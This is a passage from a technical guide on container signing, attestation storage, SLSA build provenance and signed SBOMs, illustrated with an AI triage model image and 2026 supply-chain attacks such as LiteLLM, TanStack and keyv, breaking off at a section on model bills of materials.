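In older versions of Cosign, `cosign sign` wrote a small JSON file called a simple signing payload, while `cosign attest` wrote a Statement. Cosign 3 writes a Statement for both. According to *OCI Storage Encoding Format*, part of the documentation for Tekton, a build system that runs on Kubernetes, a plain signature is now a Statement with the image's repository and digest as its subject, Cosign's own signature type as its predicate type, and an empty predicate.

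Because signatures and attestations use the same format, a valid provenance attestation can hide a broken image signature. Tekton warns that `cosign verify`, when given a public key, accepts the image if any attached bundle verifies. A deployment script should therefore check the results for an entry of the signature type instead of relying on the command's exit code.

### Predicate types

in-toto's maintainers vet a set of common predicate types, and Cosign has short names for some of them. The table combines the names in Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* with the types in Xygeni's *Attestation format*, from a software security company, and a few newer ones. For types without a short name, the user gives `--type` the full address.

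| Predicate type | Question it answers | Short name in Cosign |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Which builder made this, how, and from what? | `slsaprovenance1`, and two names for older versions |
| in-toto link | What went into one step of the process, and what came out? | `link` |
| SPDX | What does this contain? | `spdx`, `spdxjson` |
| CycloneDX | What does this contain, in a competing format? | `cyclonedx` |
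| Vulnerability scan | Which known flaws did a scanner find? | `vuln` |
| OpenVEX | Do known flaws in the components actually affect this product? | `openvex` |
| Test result | Did this pass a particular set of tests? | none |
| Runtime trace | What did the machine do during a build step? | none |
| SCAI | What attributes do this artifact and the tools behind it have? | none |
| Release | Which published version do these bytes belong to? | none |
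| Verification summary | Did a named checker approve this under a stated policy? | none |
| Simple verification result | Which properties did a checker confirm? | none |
| Cosign signature | Did this identity sign this digest? | `cosign sign` adds it |
| Cosign custom | Anything else the signer wants to state | `custom` |

Version 1.2.0 of in-toto's framework recently added the simple verification result and a type for SPDX 3, according to the release notes reproduced in GitLab's *Go*.

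Cosign uses the type `custom` if the user forgets `--type`, so a deployer who asks for the team's evaluation type would find nothing, even though the score is in the registry as `custom`. The short name `slsaprovenance` refers to an older version of the provenance format. Red Hat's list describes it as version 0.1, but the Statement in Red Hat's example has version 0.2. A team that wants the current version has to write `slsaprovenance1`.

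A verifier must check the predicate type as well as the signature, because a validly signed SBOM does not contain test scores. Cosign's command for verifying attestations about ordinary files could print "Verified OK" for a predicate of the wrong type, according to OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026). The command skipped the type check completely for bundles in the new format. Versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3 fix this.

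### Where the registry keeps attestations

A deployer usually starts with only the image, so Cosign has to store attestations where the deployer can find them from the image's digest. Before version 3, Cosign by default stored signatures under a tag made of "sha256-", the digest and ".sig", and attestations under a similar tag ending in ".att". Every registry can store such tags, but Tekton lists several drawbacks. The tags clutter a list meant for image names. No standard describes the arrangement, so every tool needs special code for it. All the attestations also share one manifest, whose digest changes whenever somebody adds another, so no single attestation has a permanent reference.

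Version 1.1 of the OCI standards replaced this workaround with a proper link, called a referrer. A manifest can now have a `subject` field containing the digest of another manifest in the same repository. Sigstore's *Cosign Bundle Specification* describes how Cosign uses it:

1. Cosign uploads the Sigstore bundle to the registry as a file.
2. It uploads a small manifest that lists this file as its only layer and the image as its `subject`.
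3. The registry adds the manifest to the image's list of referrers.
4. A verifier requests this list using the image's digest, picks the entries marked as Sigstore bundles and downloads them.

Each entry can carry notes with the predicate type and creation date, so a program looking for an SBOM doesn't have to download everything.

The signature covers the Statement's subject but not the manifest's `subject` or the notes. The registry uses the manifest's `subject` only to link the bundle to an image, so anyone who can write to the repository can attach a harmless image's attestation to a malicious image. A correct verifier would open the bundle, find the harmless image's digest in the Statement and reject the attestation, but the faulty Ruby client would have accepted it.

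Cosign 3 uses referrers by default, but some registries do not support them yet. For these registries, the bundle specification has a fallback in which the client keeps the list of referrers under a tag made from the image's digest. Sigstore's *OCI and Referrers* instead tells users to return to the old format and tags. Tekton's signing component applies the fallback automatically, but this creates a race condition. If two jobs add attestations to one image at the same moment, both may read the old list, and the last to write erases the other's entry. A workflow that signs an SBOM and an evaluation score in parallel jobs could lose one of them this way without any error message. Tekton also mentions registries that accept a referrer and then fail to return it.

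Verification tools must also look where the attestation is stored. Older versions of Cosign may miss attestations in the new layout. Kyverno, a program that decides which images a Kubernetes system may run, has an older policy type that also misses them because it looks only for the ".sig" tag.

### Copying an image to another registry

If a hospital copies the triage image into its own registry, the digest stays the same as long as the copying tool doesn't change the manifest. Every attestation is then still valid for the copy, because neither the signature nor the certificate depends on where the image is stored. The name in the Statement will still refer to the old registry, which matters only if the hospital's policy compares names.

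Copying an image may not copy its attestations. A copying tool follows the links in the manifest to the configuration file and the layers. A referrer links the other way, from the attestation to the image, so a tool that does not request the list of referrers does not copy them. A tool can miss the old tags for the same reason, since nothing in the image points to them.

Cosign deprecated its command for this purpose, `cosign copy`, in version 3.0.5, according to the release notes that GitLab reproduces. Its `save` and `load` commands, which write an image and its signatures to disk and upload them again, have handled the new bundles since 3.0.3. Sigstore documents `cosign save` for networks without an internet connection, where the verifier also needs a copy of the trusted root file. ORAS, a general registry tool, can copy an image with its referrers on request. The hospital should list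 the referrers at the destination before relying on the copy, whichever tool it picks.

Some tools change the manifest while copying an image, for instance by recompressing the layers or keeping only the version for one processor type. The changed manifest has a new digest, so the existing attestations don't apply to it.

### One image among several

The triage team may release its image for both x86 and ARM processors, with an index that covers both. If Cosign is given the index's digest, it attaches the attestation to the index. An ARM machine runs the ARM image, and anyone who looks up attestations by that image's own digest will then find none.

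A verifier that starts from the index can check the attestation there and confirm that the index lists the ARM image. This is sound for a plain signature because the index's digest covers the digests of both images. The team can also use the `--recursive` option, described in Sigstore's *cosign attest* reference, to sign each processor's image too.

A claim about an image's properties may not hold for every image in an index. If the workflow put its 1,000 questions only to the x86 image, a Statement about the index also applies the score of 918 to an ARM image that nobody tested. The ARM image might round numbers differently or use lower-precision weights, and either could change some answers. Using `--recursive` makes this worse by attaching the untested claim directly to the ARM image. The team should attach the score to the image it tested, and give each image its own SBOM.

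### A tag that moves after signing

If an attacker points the tag v1.0 to a malicious image, as happened to KICS, the attestations stay attached to the old digest. A deployer who requires them will therefore reject the new image.

A rollback is harder to catch. Suppose version 1.1 of the triage image fixes a security hole, and an attacker moves the "latest" tag back to version 1.0. The old image and its attestations are genuine, so checking the digest doesn't reveal the rollback. The Statement's name doesn't help either in Tekton's and Red Hat's examples, where it contains only the repository, without a tag. But the certificate's identity for release.yml ends in "refs/tags/v1.0", the source code tag that started the release. A deployer who expects version 1.1 can require "refs/tags/v1.1" instead. If the team signs a release predicate, it also contains the version.

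A tag can also be reassigned to a different image between the check and the download. The deployer should resolve the tag to a digest once, then verify and run that digest.

### A model without a digest

The predicate can mention things that the Statement's subject does not cover. Suppose the team's evaluation predicate contains the field "model" with the value "triage-8b". This is harmless in the example because the image contains the weights, so its digest covers them. Many teams keep the weights elsewhere and have the inference server download them by name when it starts. Someone can then replace the weights under that name without changing the image, and the attestation of 918 still passes verification.

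The predicate should therefore contain the digest of the weights next to the name, or the Statement should list the weights as a second subject. Either method works only if the deployer checks the weights against the recorded digest. A verifier that has only the image will find the image's digest among the subjects and report a match, whatever weights the server later loads.

The standard tools check little of what is inside a predicate, as a Red Hat training exercise shows. The exercise takes a complete Statement about an artifact whose digest is 64 zeros and passes it to Cosign as a predicate. Cosign wraps it in a second Statement about a real image and signs that. The image then passes all three built-in checks in Conforma, a policy checker, which cover the image's signature, the attestation's signature and the attestation's syntax. None of them checks the digest in the inner Statement,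 which is treated only as data unless someone writes a Conforma rule to check it.

### Attestations that are missing

If the triage image has no vulnerability scan attached, the deployer cannot tell whether the team never ran one, a copying tool dropped it, it was lost when two jobs raced, or an attacker deleted it, because the registry returns the same empty list in each case. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), by Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog, makes the general point while applying the in-toto format to records of AI coding agents. The envelope makes edits to the payload detectable but does not prevent deletion, and a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact.

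The usual policy is to reject an image if a required attestation is missing. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* quotes Dan Lorenc's advice that systems should "fail closed rather than open", on the assumption that an attacker can delete or hide any attestation. DevGuard's *attestations*, the documentation of a security tool, gives an example rule that rejects any image that doesn't have both an SBOM and a list of vulnerability exceptions. Under such a rule, deleting attestations can block a deployment but cannot get a bad image accepted.

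This works only for attestations that support using an image, such as a passing scan, which a deployer can require. A warning that the team attaches later, such as "do not use this image", does not protect deployers if an attacker can remove it. Withdrawals need a channel that the registry does not control, such as the deployer's own blocklist.

### Attestations that disagree

Suppose release.yml ran the evaluation twice on the same image and signed a score of 905 on Monday and 918 on Tuesday. Both attestations are valid and have the same subject and type. The in-toto specification defines how to match Statements to artifacts but not how to rank them, so the deployer's rule has to specify which attestation to use.

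One rule accepts the image if any attestation shows a score of at least 915. Deleting attestations cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance under this rule, but the team can repeat the test until it passes. A stricter rule rejects the image if any attestation shows a score below 915. This prevents a passing score on Tuesday from overriding a failing one on Monday, unless someone deletes Monday's attestation. A rule that uses the most recent score has both weaknesses. A deployer who uses it should at least read the time from the signed timestamp, since anyone with write access can alter the date in the registry's notes. No rule that looks only at the registry's list can resist both repeated testing and deletion.

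Attestations can also be deleted in normal use, without an attacker. `cosign attest` has a `--replace` option, and Pulumi, a tool for configuring infrastructure through code, has a setting for conflicting predicate values. Both are convenient for correcting an SBOM, but replacing an attestation of evaluation scores removes the evidence of an earlier attempt. Rekor keeps at most a hash of the old attestation.

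A deployer can reduce the problem by requiring a signed summary from a checker that examined the attestations early. SLSA, a framework for grading the security of software builds, defines a predicate for this in *Verification summary*. The checker identifies itself, the time and the policy it applied, and can list the digests of the attestations it examined. If the checker ran on Monday evening and listed the 905 attestation, the summary would still contain its digest if someone deleted the attestation on Tuesday. The deployer has to rely on the checker having run in time, and the checker can't find results that the team never signed.

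## Build provenance: where an image came from

To find out where the triage image came from, a deployer needs its build provenance, the predicate that records which builder made an artifact, from which source and with which inputs. Most tools write it in the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which defines build levels 0 to 3. According to SLSA's *What's new*, the main addition in the current version, 1.2, is a Source Track, a separate set of levels for how a team manages its code. The provenance format's type name still ends in "v1" because SLSA changes that number only when older software could no longer read the format. Documents that mention "SLSA 4" use a scale from before version 1.0.

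### What the predicate contains

The predicate has two halves, a build definition that lists the inputs and run details that identify the run. Four parts matter most to a deployer:

- **External parameters** are values that someone outside the build platform chose, such as the repository and the tag. SLSA calls them untrusted and requires verifiers to check them.
- **Internal parameters** are values that the platform set itself. They help with debugging, and a deployer can ignore them.
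- **Resolved dependencies** are the files that the build used, with their digests. If the external parameter is a tag, the commit that the tag pointed to goes here.
- **The builder identity** is a single name for everything that must work correctly for the record to be true, including the hardware and the people who run the service.

For the triage image, the predicate could look like this:

```json
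{
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "github-actions-buildtypes/workflow/v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "workflow": {
        "repository": "example/triage",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v1.0",
        "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
      }
    },
    "internalParameters": {
      "repository_id": "81203344",
      "event_name": "push"
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      { "uri": "git+example/triage@refs/tags/v1.0",
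        "digest": { "gitCommit": "5b1e07...c93a" } },
      { "name": "base model",
        "digest": { "sha256": "e41d88...2f60" } }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "actions/runner/github-hosted" },
    "metadata": { "invocationId": "example/triage/runs/7310/attempts/1" }
  }
}
```

The example again shortens web addresses and digests. The image's own digest belongs in the Statement's subject.

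| Field | Who supplies the value | What the deployer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest (subject) | The job, which hashes the image it built | Compares it with the image |
| External parameters | Whoever started the build; GitHub records their choice | Compares them with the expected values and rejects unfamiliar fields |
| Internal parameters | GitHub | Usually nothing |
| Source commit | GitHub, which looks up the tag | Checks that the commit belongs to the release |
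| Base model | The project | Treats it as the project's own claim |
| Builder identity | GitHub | Decides how far to believe the other fields |

The platform confirms that the run used tag v1.0, but it cannot verify that v1.0 was the right version to build. Its assurance is weaker for the base model, because GitHub does not track which files a workflow step downloads. The team added that entry itself, and nothing in the record would have revealed its omission. SLSA treats the list of dependencies as best effort even at level 3. The record does not cover how training turned the base model into the team's weights.

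A verifier also needs a list of which signers to accept for each builder. Otherwise any team could sign a predicate that names Google Cloud Build as its builder and have it accepted. The builder identity alone determines the SLSA level, so a platform that offers both weaker and stronger builds must give each kind its own identity.

### The levels and the attackers they stop

| Level | Requirement | What it stops | What remains possible |
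|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is missing from the repository | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | An attacker who alters the image after the build or uploads a substitute | Malicious code inside the build can forge parts of the record |
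| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the signing secret away from their steps | Build steps that forge the record, and builds that interfere with one another | Malicious source code, or a compromise of the platform itself |

The requirements come from SLSA's Build track, where the step from level 2 to level 3 is the hardest. The triage workflow is an example of the difficulty because it generates provenance in the same job that compiles the server and downloads its packages. Any program in that job can request the job's OIDC token, so a malicious one could sign its own predicate.

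A verifier can detect whether such a program has falsified the predicate's repository, commit or run by comparing them with those in the certificate. But the certificate does not contain the image's digest, so a malicious package could build a different image on the same machine and sign provenance for it, with every other field correct.

A level 3 builder takes the signing out of the job's reach. On GitHub, one way to arrange this is as follows:

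1. release.yml calls a shared build workflow, which the triage repository cannot edit.
2. One job in the shared workflow runs the team's build commands. It has no permission to request an OIDC token.
3. This job passes on only the digest of the finished image.
4. A second job, on a fresh machine that runs none of the team's code, takes the repository, commit and parameters from GitHub. It then writes the predicate and signs it.

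A malicious package in step 2 can still change the image's contents, and therefore its digest, but it cannot access the token or change the other fields. The team cannot bypass the shared workflow by signing a predicate in release.yml, because the certificate would then name release.yml and a deployer who requires the shared workflow would reject it. Whoever controls the shared workflow can still forge anything, so the deployer now has to trust them.

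Building and signing in separate jobs departs from GitLab's advice to do both in one job, but passing the image's digest from the first job to the second mostly removes the risk of the image being swapped in between, because a swapped image would not match the digest.

Level 3 also requires that one build cannot influence another. On 11 May 2026 an attacker exploited the lack of this isolation at TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the repository, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the real repository's privileges. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the files, which read the OIDC token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages directly to npm. The worm inside them spread to more than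 170 packages, and the attack later reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

All 84 had valid provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports said that this provenance met level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its scale, but its claim follows directly from the requirements, which forbid both the shared cache and the exposed signing identity. The workflow's tests caught a problem and both release runs failed, but the packages were already public. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have flagged the attack within minutes.

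### What a valid statement proves

Suppose the signature on the triage image's provenance verifies, the digest matches, and the deployer accepts this signer for this builder. At level 3, the deployer can then conclude that GitHub ran release.yml from example/triage at commit 5b1e07 with the listed external parameters, and that this run produced the image. The conclusion holds as long as GitHub, Sigstore and the owners of the shared workflow did their part. At level 2, it also requires that no program in the job misused the token.

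The deployer learns nothing about whether anyone reviewed the commit, whether the team meant to release it, or whether the code is safe.

### A stolen publishing credential: Trivy and LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. Its compromise in March 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that many teams run in CI to look for known vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw exploited one of Trivy's workflows around the end of February and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

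On 19 March they returned and released a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, the ready-made step that runs the scanner in a workflow. Hartman and Johnson (2026) later counted 76 of 77 tags moved. CI jobs that requested the step by tag then ran a program that collected passwords and keys.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's founders, describes weaknesses in the project's pipeline. Every step ran in a shared CircleCI environment that held permanent credentials for PyPI, the Python package registry. The pipeline also installed Trivy without pinning its version. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions searched the user's machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. According to LiteLLM's *Security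 Update* (2026), the upload bypassed the project's CI and no malicious code reached the main branch.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the interval down into stages. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 installs in that time. Fewer than half fetched a malicious version, mostly because the rest were pinned to an older one. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected for the same reason.

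A provenance check that accepts only files from the project's own release workflow would have rejected both versions. The attacker had a password for the registry but did not control a build in the LiteLLM repository, so they could not have obtained a certificate naming that repository.

Nobody could have applied that rule on the day of the attack, though, because LiteLLM had no earlier attestations and a missing one would have looked normal. LiteLLM moved to trusted publishing, in which a CI job's OIDC token replaces the stored password, only after the attack. In October, PyPI still did not accept CircleCI for trusted publishing, according to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026).

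Trusted publishing alone might not have protected LiteLLM either. If the Trivy scan had run in the job that publishes releases, the malicious scanner could have requested that job's token, as the code in the TanStack cache did. LiteLLM has since planned separate environments for tests, scans and publishing, which would prevent this. It also signs its container images with Cosign, but uses one stored key for every release. Those signatures would expose an image uploaded with a stolen registry password, but they contain no build record.

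By contrast, *Your Security Scanner Just Got Weaponized* (del Águila, 2026) reports that for Trivy's own malicious release, the attackers pushed a tag to the real repository, and Trivy's automated pipeline built and published the result. If so, any provenance from that pipeline would have been genuine, and a provenance check would have accepted the malicious scanner that started the sequence.

### An attacker inside the repository

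Protecting the main branch may not be enough to prevent malicious releases. In June 2026, attackers who had taken over a Red Hat developer's GitHub account published more than 30 malicious npm packages. Red Hat had blocked direct pushes to main, so the attackers published from new branches that each contained a counterfeit release workflow and lasted between 1 and 73 seconds. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that this worked because npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. The provenance was valid, and Sigstore's log still records that one of the packages came from the branch oidc-61fff775. A deployer who accepted only releases from main or a version tag would have rejected that package.

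The attack on keyv, a JavaScript caching library with roughly 127 million weekly downloads, would have passed that check too. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over its maintainer's account. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reconstructed the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | A commit adds the malicious files and a command that runs them on installation |
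| 09:08 | A comment from the same account warns people not to merge or publish |
| 09:18 | The malicious code reaches the main branch without a recorded merge |
| 09:24 | Another commit deletes a test that ran the malicious code |
| 09:35 | keyv 6.0.0 appears on npm, with genuine provenance in Rekor |
| 10:09 to 10:14 | Nine related packages follow, all from a single workflow run |
| 10:28 | A malicious version of ecto, another of the maintainer's projects, follows |

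Someone with access to the account, perhaps the maintainer, noticed the intrusion within six minutes, but the release still went out 27 minutes later. Its provenance correctly lists the repository, the tag v6.0.0, the commit and the workflow, so even a strict policy would have accepted it.

The malware then spread by itself, using npm tokens collected from infected machines to publish malicious versions of other people's packages. A commentary in SC Media put the total at more than 1,280 packages with over 2 billion monthly installs. A day after the attack, Wiz (2026), a cloud security company, counted just over 400 distinct packages. Corgea (2026) explains that some trackers count packages and others count versions, and that they counted at different times.

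The GHAPPIER attack on 9 September 2026 was much smaller and targeted dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI models to outside tools. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes and changed three lines so that any push to main would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. Version 0.2.20 failed to install. Version 0.2.21 worked and was the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That version gave the attacker remote control of any machine that started the program. The attestation, which is still in Sigstore's log, points to the attacker's commit.

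### Whether provenance adds much

After attacks like these, some critics conclude that provenance is of little use. In the SC Media commentary, Brad LaPorte, marketing chief of the security company Morphisec, argues that provenance "attests to the build, not the code". Whoever controls a maintainer's account can make the pipeline sign anything, and every check will then pass. A developer about to install a package wants to know whether it will steal their passwords, and provenance does not show that.

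BoostSecurity makes a related criticism, comparing provenance to the browser padlock, which many people took to mean that a site was safe when it showed only that the connection was encrypted. It also quotes the researcher Adnan Khan, who says that trusted publishing merely turns GitHub access tokens into "the new npm token". Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, describes a campaign in which attackers used fake meeting or review software to infect the machines of many leading maintainers.

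Critics are right that provenance did not stop keyv or GHAPPIER and that people misread it, but this doesn't show that provenance adds little.

Provenance can stop an attacker who has only a registry password, as in the LiteLLM attack. The keyv worm shows how common such attackers are. Datadog's timeline contains 11 malicious versions that came from the maintainer's own workflows, but the worm generally spread through stolen npm tokens, a method that produced no provenance. If Wiz's count of 400 packages is right, a rule requiring provenance could have blocked most of the outbreak. The rule would have worked only for packages that already had provenance, and many npm packages have never had any. Deployers can handle this by watching for a new version that lacks the provenance earlier versions had.

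This advantage may shrink. The keyv malware also contained code, aimed at a single project, to request an OIDC token and generate its own SLSA provenance. Datadog found no proof that this code ever ran successfully, but other attackers can copy the idea.

Provenance also links a malicious package to the commit it was built from. GitHub no longer shows some of the attackers' commits and branches, and npm has removed the packages, but the log entries remain. An investigator can trace a bad keyv package to its exact commit and workflow run, and can use the run that built a bad Cacheable package to find the eight others it produced.

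Provenance can speed up recovery. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, in December 2024, the first malicious releases came through the project's workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. Nesbitt notes that this difference let investigators tell the two groups apart and see that they had to fix both the workflow and the token. LiteLLM had no attestations, so its team had to download its last 20 PyPI releases and compare each with the source code. It released nothing new for six days. Provenance would have shortened the comparison, though probably not the rest of the investigation.

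Nobody seems to have measured how much time provenance saves. When the security company CloudSEK published its report eleven days after the GHAPPIER release, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning, although the attacker's commit had been in the public log the whole time.

### Controls for the remaining gap

The table shows which controls would have blocked each malicious release in the form it took, provided that someone had enforced them.

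| Control | LiteLLM | TanStack | Red Hat | keyv | GHAPPIER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requires provenance from the expected repository and workflow | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| User also requires a level 3 builder | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the attacker calls the same builder | No | No |
| User also requires main or a version tag | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Project requires a second person to approve changes to main | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
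| Project requires a person to approve each release | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| User waits three days before installing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring review by a second person is the most direct defense against attacks like keyv and GHAPPIER, where one stolen account was enough to change the main branch. The project has to enforce this rule on the branch, since an attacker can skip an optional review. On GitHub, a project should also tie publishing to a protected environment that accepts only the release branch. Otherwise an attacker can bypass main, as the Red Hat attackers did.

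Deployers cannot normally see whether a project follows these rules. SLSA's Source Track is meant to change this by recording, for each commit, whether branch protection was active, whether the required reviews took place and which accounts took part. A deployer could then require these records along with the build provenance, and the keyv commits would have failed that check.

Many projects, however, have only one maintainer and so nobody to review changes. Release approval suits them better. npm has offered staged publishing since 22 May 2026, according to Dr. Web's *npm zwingt zur 2FA* (2026). A new version waits in a queue until a maintainer confirms it with a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key, and a project can make npm reject direct uploads from its workflows. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the Red Hat attack ten days later, but expects few maintainers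 to enable it. The entries for keyv and GHAPPIER are marked "probably" because an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer may be able to capture the second factor too.

*Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers both release approval and the revocation of stolen credentials. Revoking credentials completely and quickly is difficult. Trivy replaced its credentials incompletely, which let the attackers back in, and the stolen Red Hat account was still active nine and a half hours after its first malicious push.

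Waiting before installing a new release works in every column because researchers usually find such malware quickly. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the database entry for keyv 6.0.0, appeared 1 hour and 44 minutes after the release. PyPI recommends waiting about three days, except for urgent security fixes. That delay would not help against malware that stays inactive for a week.

Rebuilding the software from source on independent machines and comparing the results would have exposed the malicious code in the TanStack packages, because that code came from the cache, not the source. The same check would have missed the keyv malware, because each rebuild would have reproduced it.

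Code review is also less useful for the triage team's model weights than for its code. A reviewer can read a change to the inference server line by line. But if release.yml refers to the 16 GB of weights by digest, a new model appears in the pull request as one changed line with a new 64-character hexadecimal digest, and the reviewer can't tell from it whether the new weights are the ones the team trained.

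## Signed bills of materials: what an artifact contains

Provenance traces the triage image to a commit, but most of the code in the image never passed through the team's repository. It came from the operating system layer, Python packages and their dependencies. The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists all of these. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partner bodies, describes it as a nested inventory, since each component can have components of its own. Each entry should give a name, version, producer, licence and digest, plus an identifier for looking the component up in vulnerability databases. The identifier is usually a package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7` for the first malicious LiteLLM release.

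The two dominant formats are SPDX, an ISO standard from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, an Ecma International standard from the software security foundation OWASP. Both can list packages, and CISA tells organisations to accept any widely used format. The formats differ more in how they describe models and datasets.

### Attaching the list to the image

Chainguard's *How to Sign an SBOM with Cosign* goes through the process with a small demonstration image. For the triage image the commands would be:

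```
syft "$IMAGE" -o spdx-json > triage.spdx.json

cosign attest --type spdxjson --predicate triage.spdx.json "$IMAGE"

cosign verify-attestation --type spdxjson \
  --certificate-identity="$WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer="$ISSUER" "$IMAGE"
```

Syft, an open-source scanner, reads the image and writes the list. Cosign then attests to the list under the identity of release.yml, with the image's digest as the subject. The deployer runs the third command and decodes the list from the envelope that Cosign prints.

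As with signing, all three commands should refer to the image by digest. The example in *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) uses the tag v1.4.2 for both the scan and the attestation, so the list and the attestation could be about different images.

People often say "signed SBOM" without specifying what the signer signed:

| What the publisher provides | What the deployer can check | What can still go wrong |
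|---|---|---|
| An SBOM file | Nothing about its origin | Anyone with access to the download page can edit the list |
| An SBOM file with a signature over it | Who signed the list, and that nobody has changed it since | Someone can supply the genuine list for version 1.0 with the image for version 1.1 |
| An SBOM attested to the image's digest | Who signed the list, that nobody has changed it, and which image it is about | The signer can be mistaken or lying |

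A signed bill of materials file can serve the same purpose as an attestation if it includes the image's digest, but the deployer then has to compare that digest with the image's. Cosign makes that comparison when it verifies an attestation.

A valid SBOM attestation therefore proves that release.yml published this list for this image. The signature identifies only the SBOM's signer, and anyone can scan a public image and attest to the result. For this reason, CISA keeps separate fields for a component's producer and the SBOM's author. Chainguard's tutorial overstates what the attestation verifies when it says that the organisation that created the image also generated the SBOM.

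The attestation also does not show that the list is complete or correct. CISA suggests other checks for that, such as analysis of the compiled programs. Elsewhere in the same document, CISA is more optimistic. It writes that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", and that a recipient should be able to conclude from a component's absence that a new vulnerability in it does not affect them. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, and scanners miss components even when the supplier is honest.

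### Finding every image with a vulnerable library

The list is most useful months after the release. Suppose that researchers announce a flaw in a library that the triage image and some of the team's 40 other images may contain. If the team has kept every SBOM in a searchable inventory, it can respond without downloading a single image:

1. Search the inventory for the library's package URL and the affected versions.
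2. Collect the digests of the images whose lists match.
3. Compare these with the digests of the images now running.
4. Rebuild and replace the ones that appear in both.

The attestation supplies the digest that connects steps 2 and 3. If the SBOM were filed under "triage, latest", the team would not know which image it described.

Bisi thinks most SBOM programmes fail at this stage because the files sit in a CI storage bucket that nobody searches. He recommends keeping one copy in the registry with the image, for checks at deployment, and another in an inventory such as OWASP's Dependency-Track, which compares stored SBOMs with new vulnerability reports.

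A component that matches a known vulnerability isn't always dangerous, since the program may never call the faulty function. Publishers can say so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which gives a product one of four statuses for each vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status is still only a claim, and a false one is worse than none because it gives readers a reason to stop investigating.

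### What scanners miss

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, sort SBOM tools by what they read:

| Kind of tool | What it reads | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-based, such as Syft and Trivy | Package records, build files and container images | Code without a package record |
| Binary analysis | Compiled programs, including text and metadata left inside them | Libraries that leave no recognisable trace |
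| Source analysis | The code repository, including code copied from elsewhere | Whatever the build adds later |

Static linking creates the first gap. A compiler can copy a library's machine code into the finished program instead of leaving it in a separate file. If the triage inference server included a matrix library this way, the image would contain the library's code and its flaws but no package record for it. Some languages reduce the problem. Go, for example, normally writes a list of modules into each program it compiles, and scanners can read that list.

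Copied source code is harder to track. A developer who needs one function from an image decoder may paste the file into the repository, change a few names and forget where it came from. No record exists because no package manager was involved. Source analysis can find such copies by comparing the code with known projects, but edits make the match less certain.

A scan of a finished image can't list components added later. If the triage container installs a Python package or downloads its weights when it starts, the scan will find at most the script that does so. The same image can then run different code on different days with an unchanged SBOM.

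Bisi advises teams to generate the SBOM from the final image, because one made from source files misses the base image and anything that the build changes. If a team makes only one SBOM, this is the right one. A scan of the final image can miss a statically linked library, but the compiler reads that library, so a second SBOM made during the build can catch it. CISA's new "generation context" field records whether an SBOM was made before, during or after the build, and a deployer should check it before concluding that the image lacks a component because the SBOM doesn't list it.

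Bisi also recommends signing immediately after the scan, in the same job, but this would give a compromised scanner, such as the malicious Trivy release, access to the job's OIDC token. If the scanner ran in a separate job without that access, it could still write a false list, but it couldn't use the token to sign anything else.

Even a complete SBOM doesn't show whether the listed components are safe. Bisi cites the 2024 XZ Utils attack, in which a trusted contributor hid a backdoor in a compression library. An accurate SBOM would have listed the library under its proper name and version without revealing the backdoor. Once others had found the backdoor, the SBOM's owner could have used the same entry to identify which images to replace.

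### Bills of materials for models

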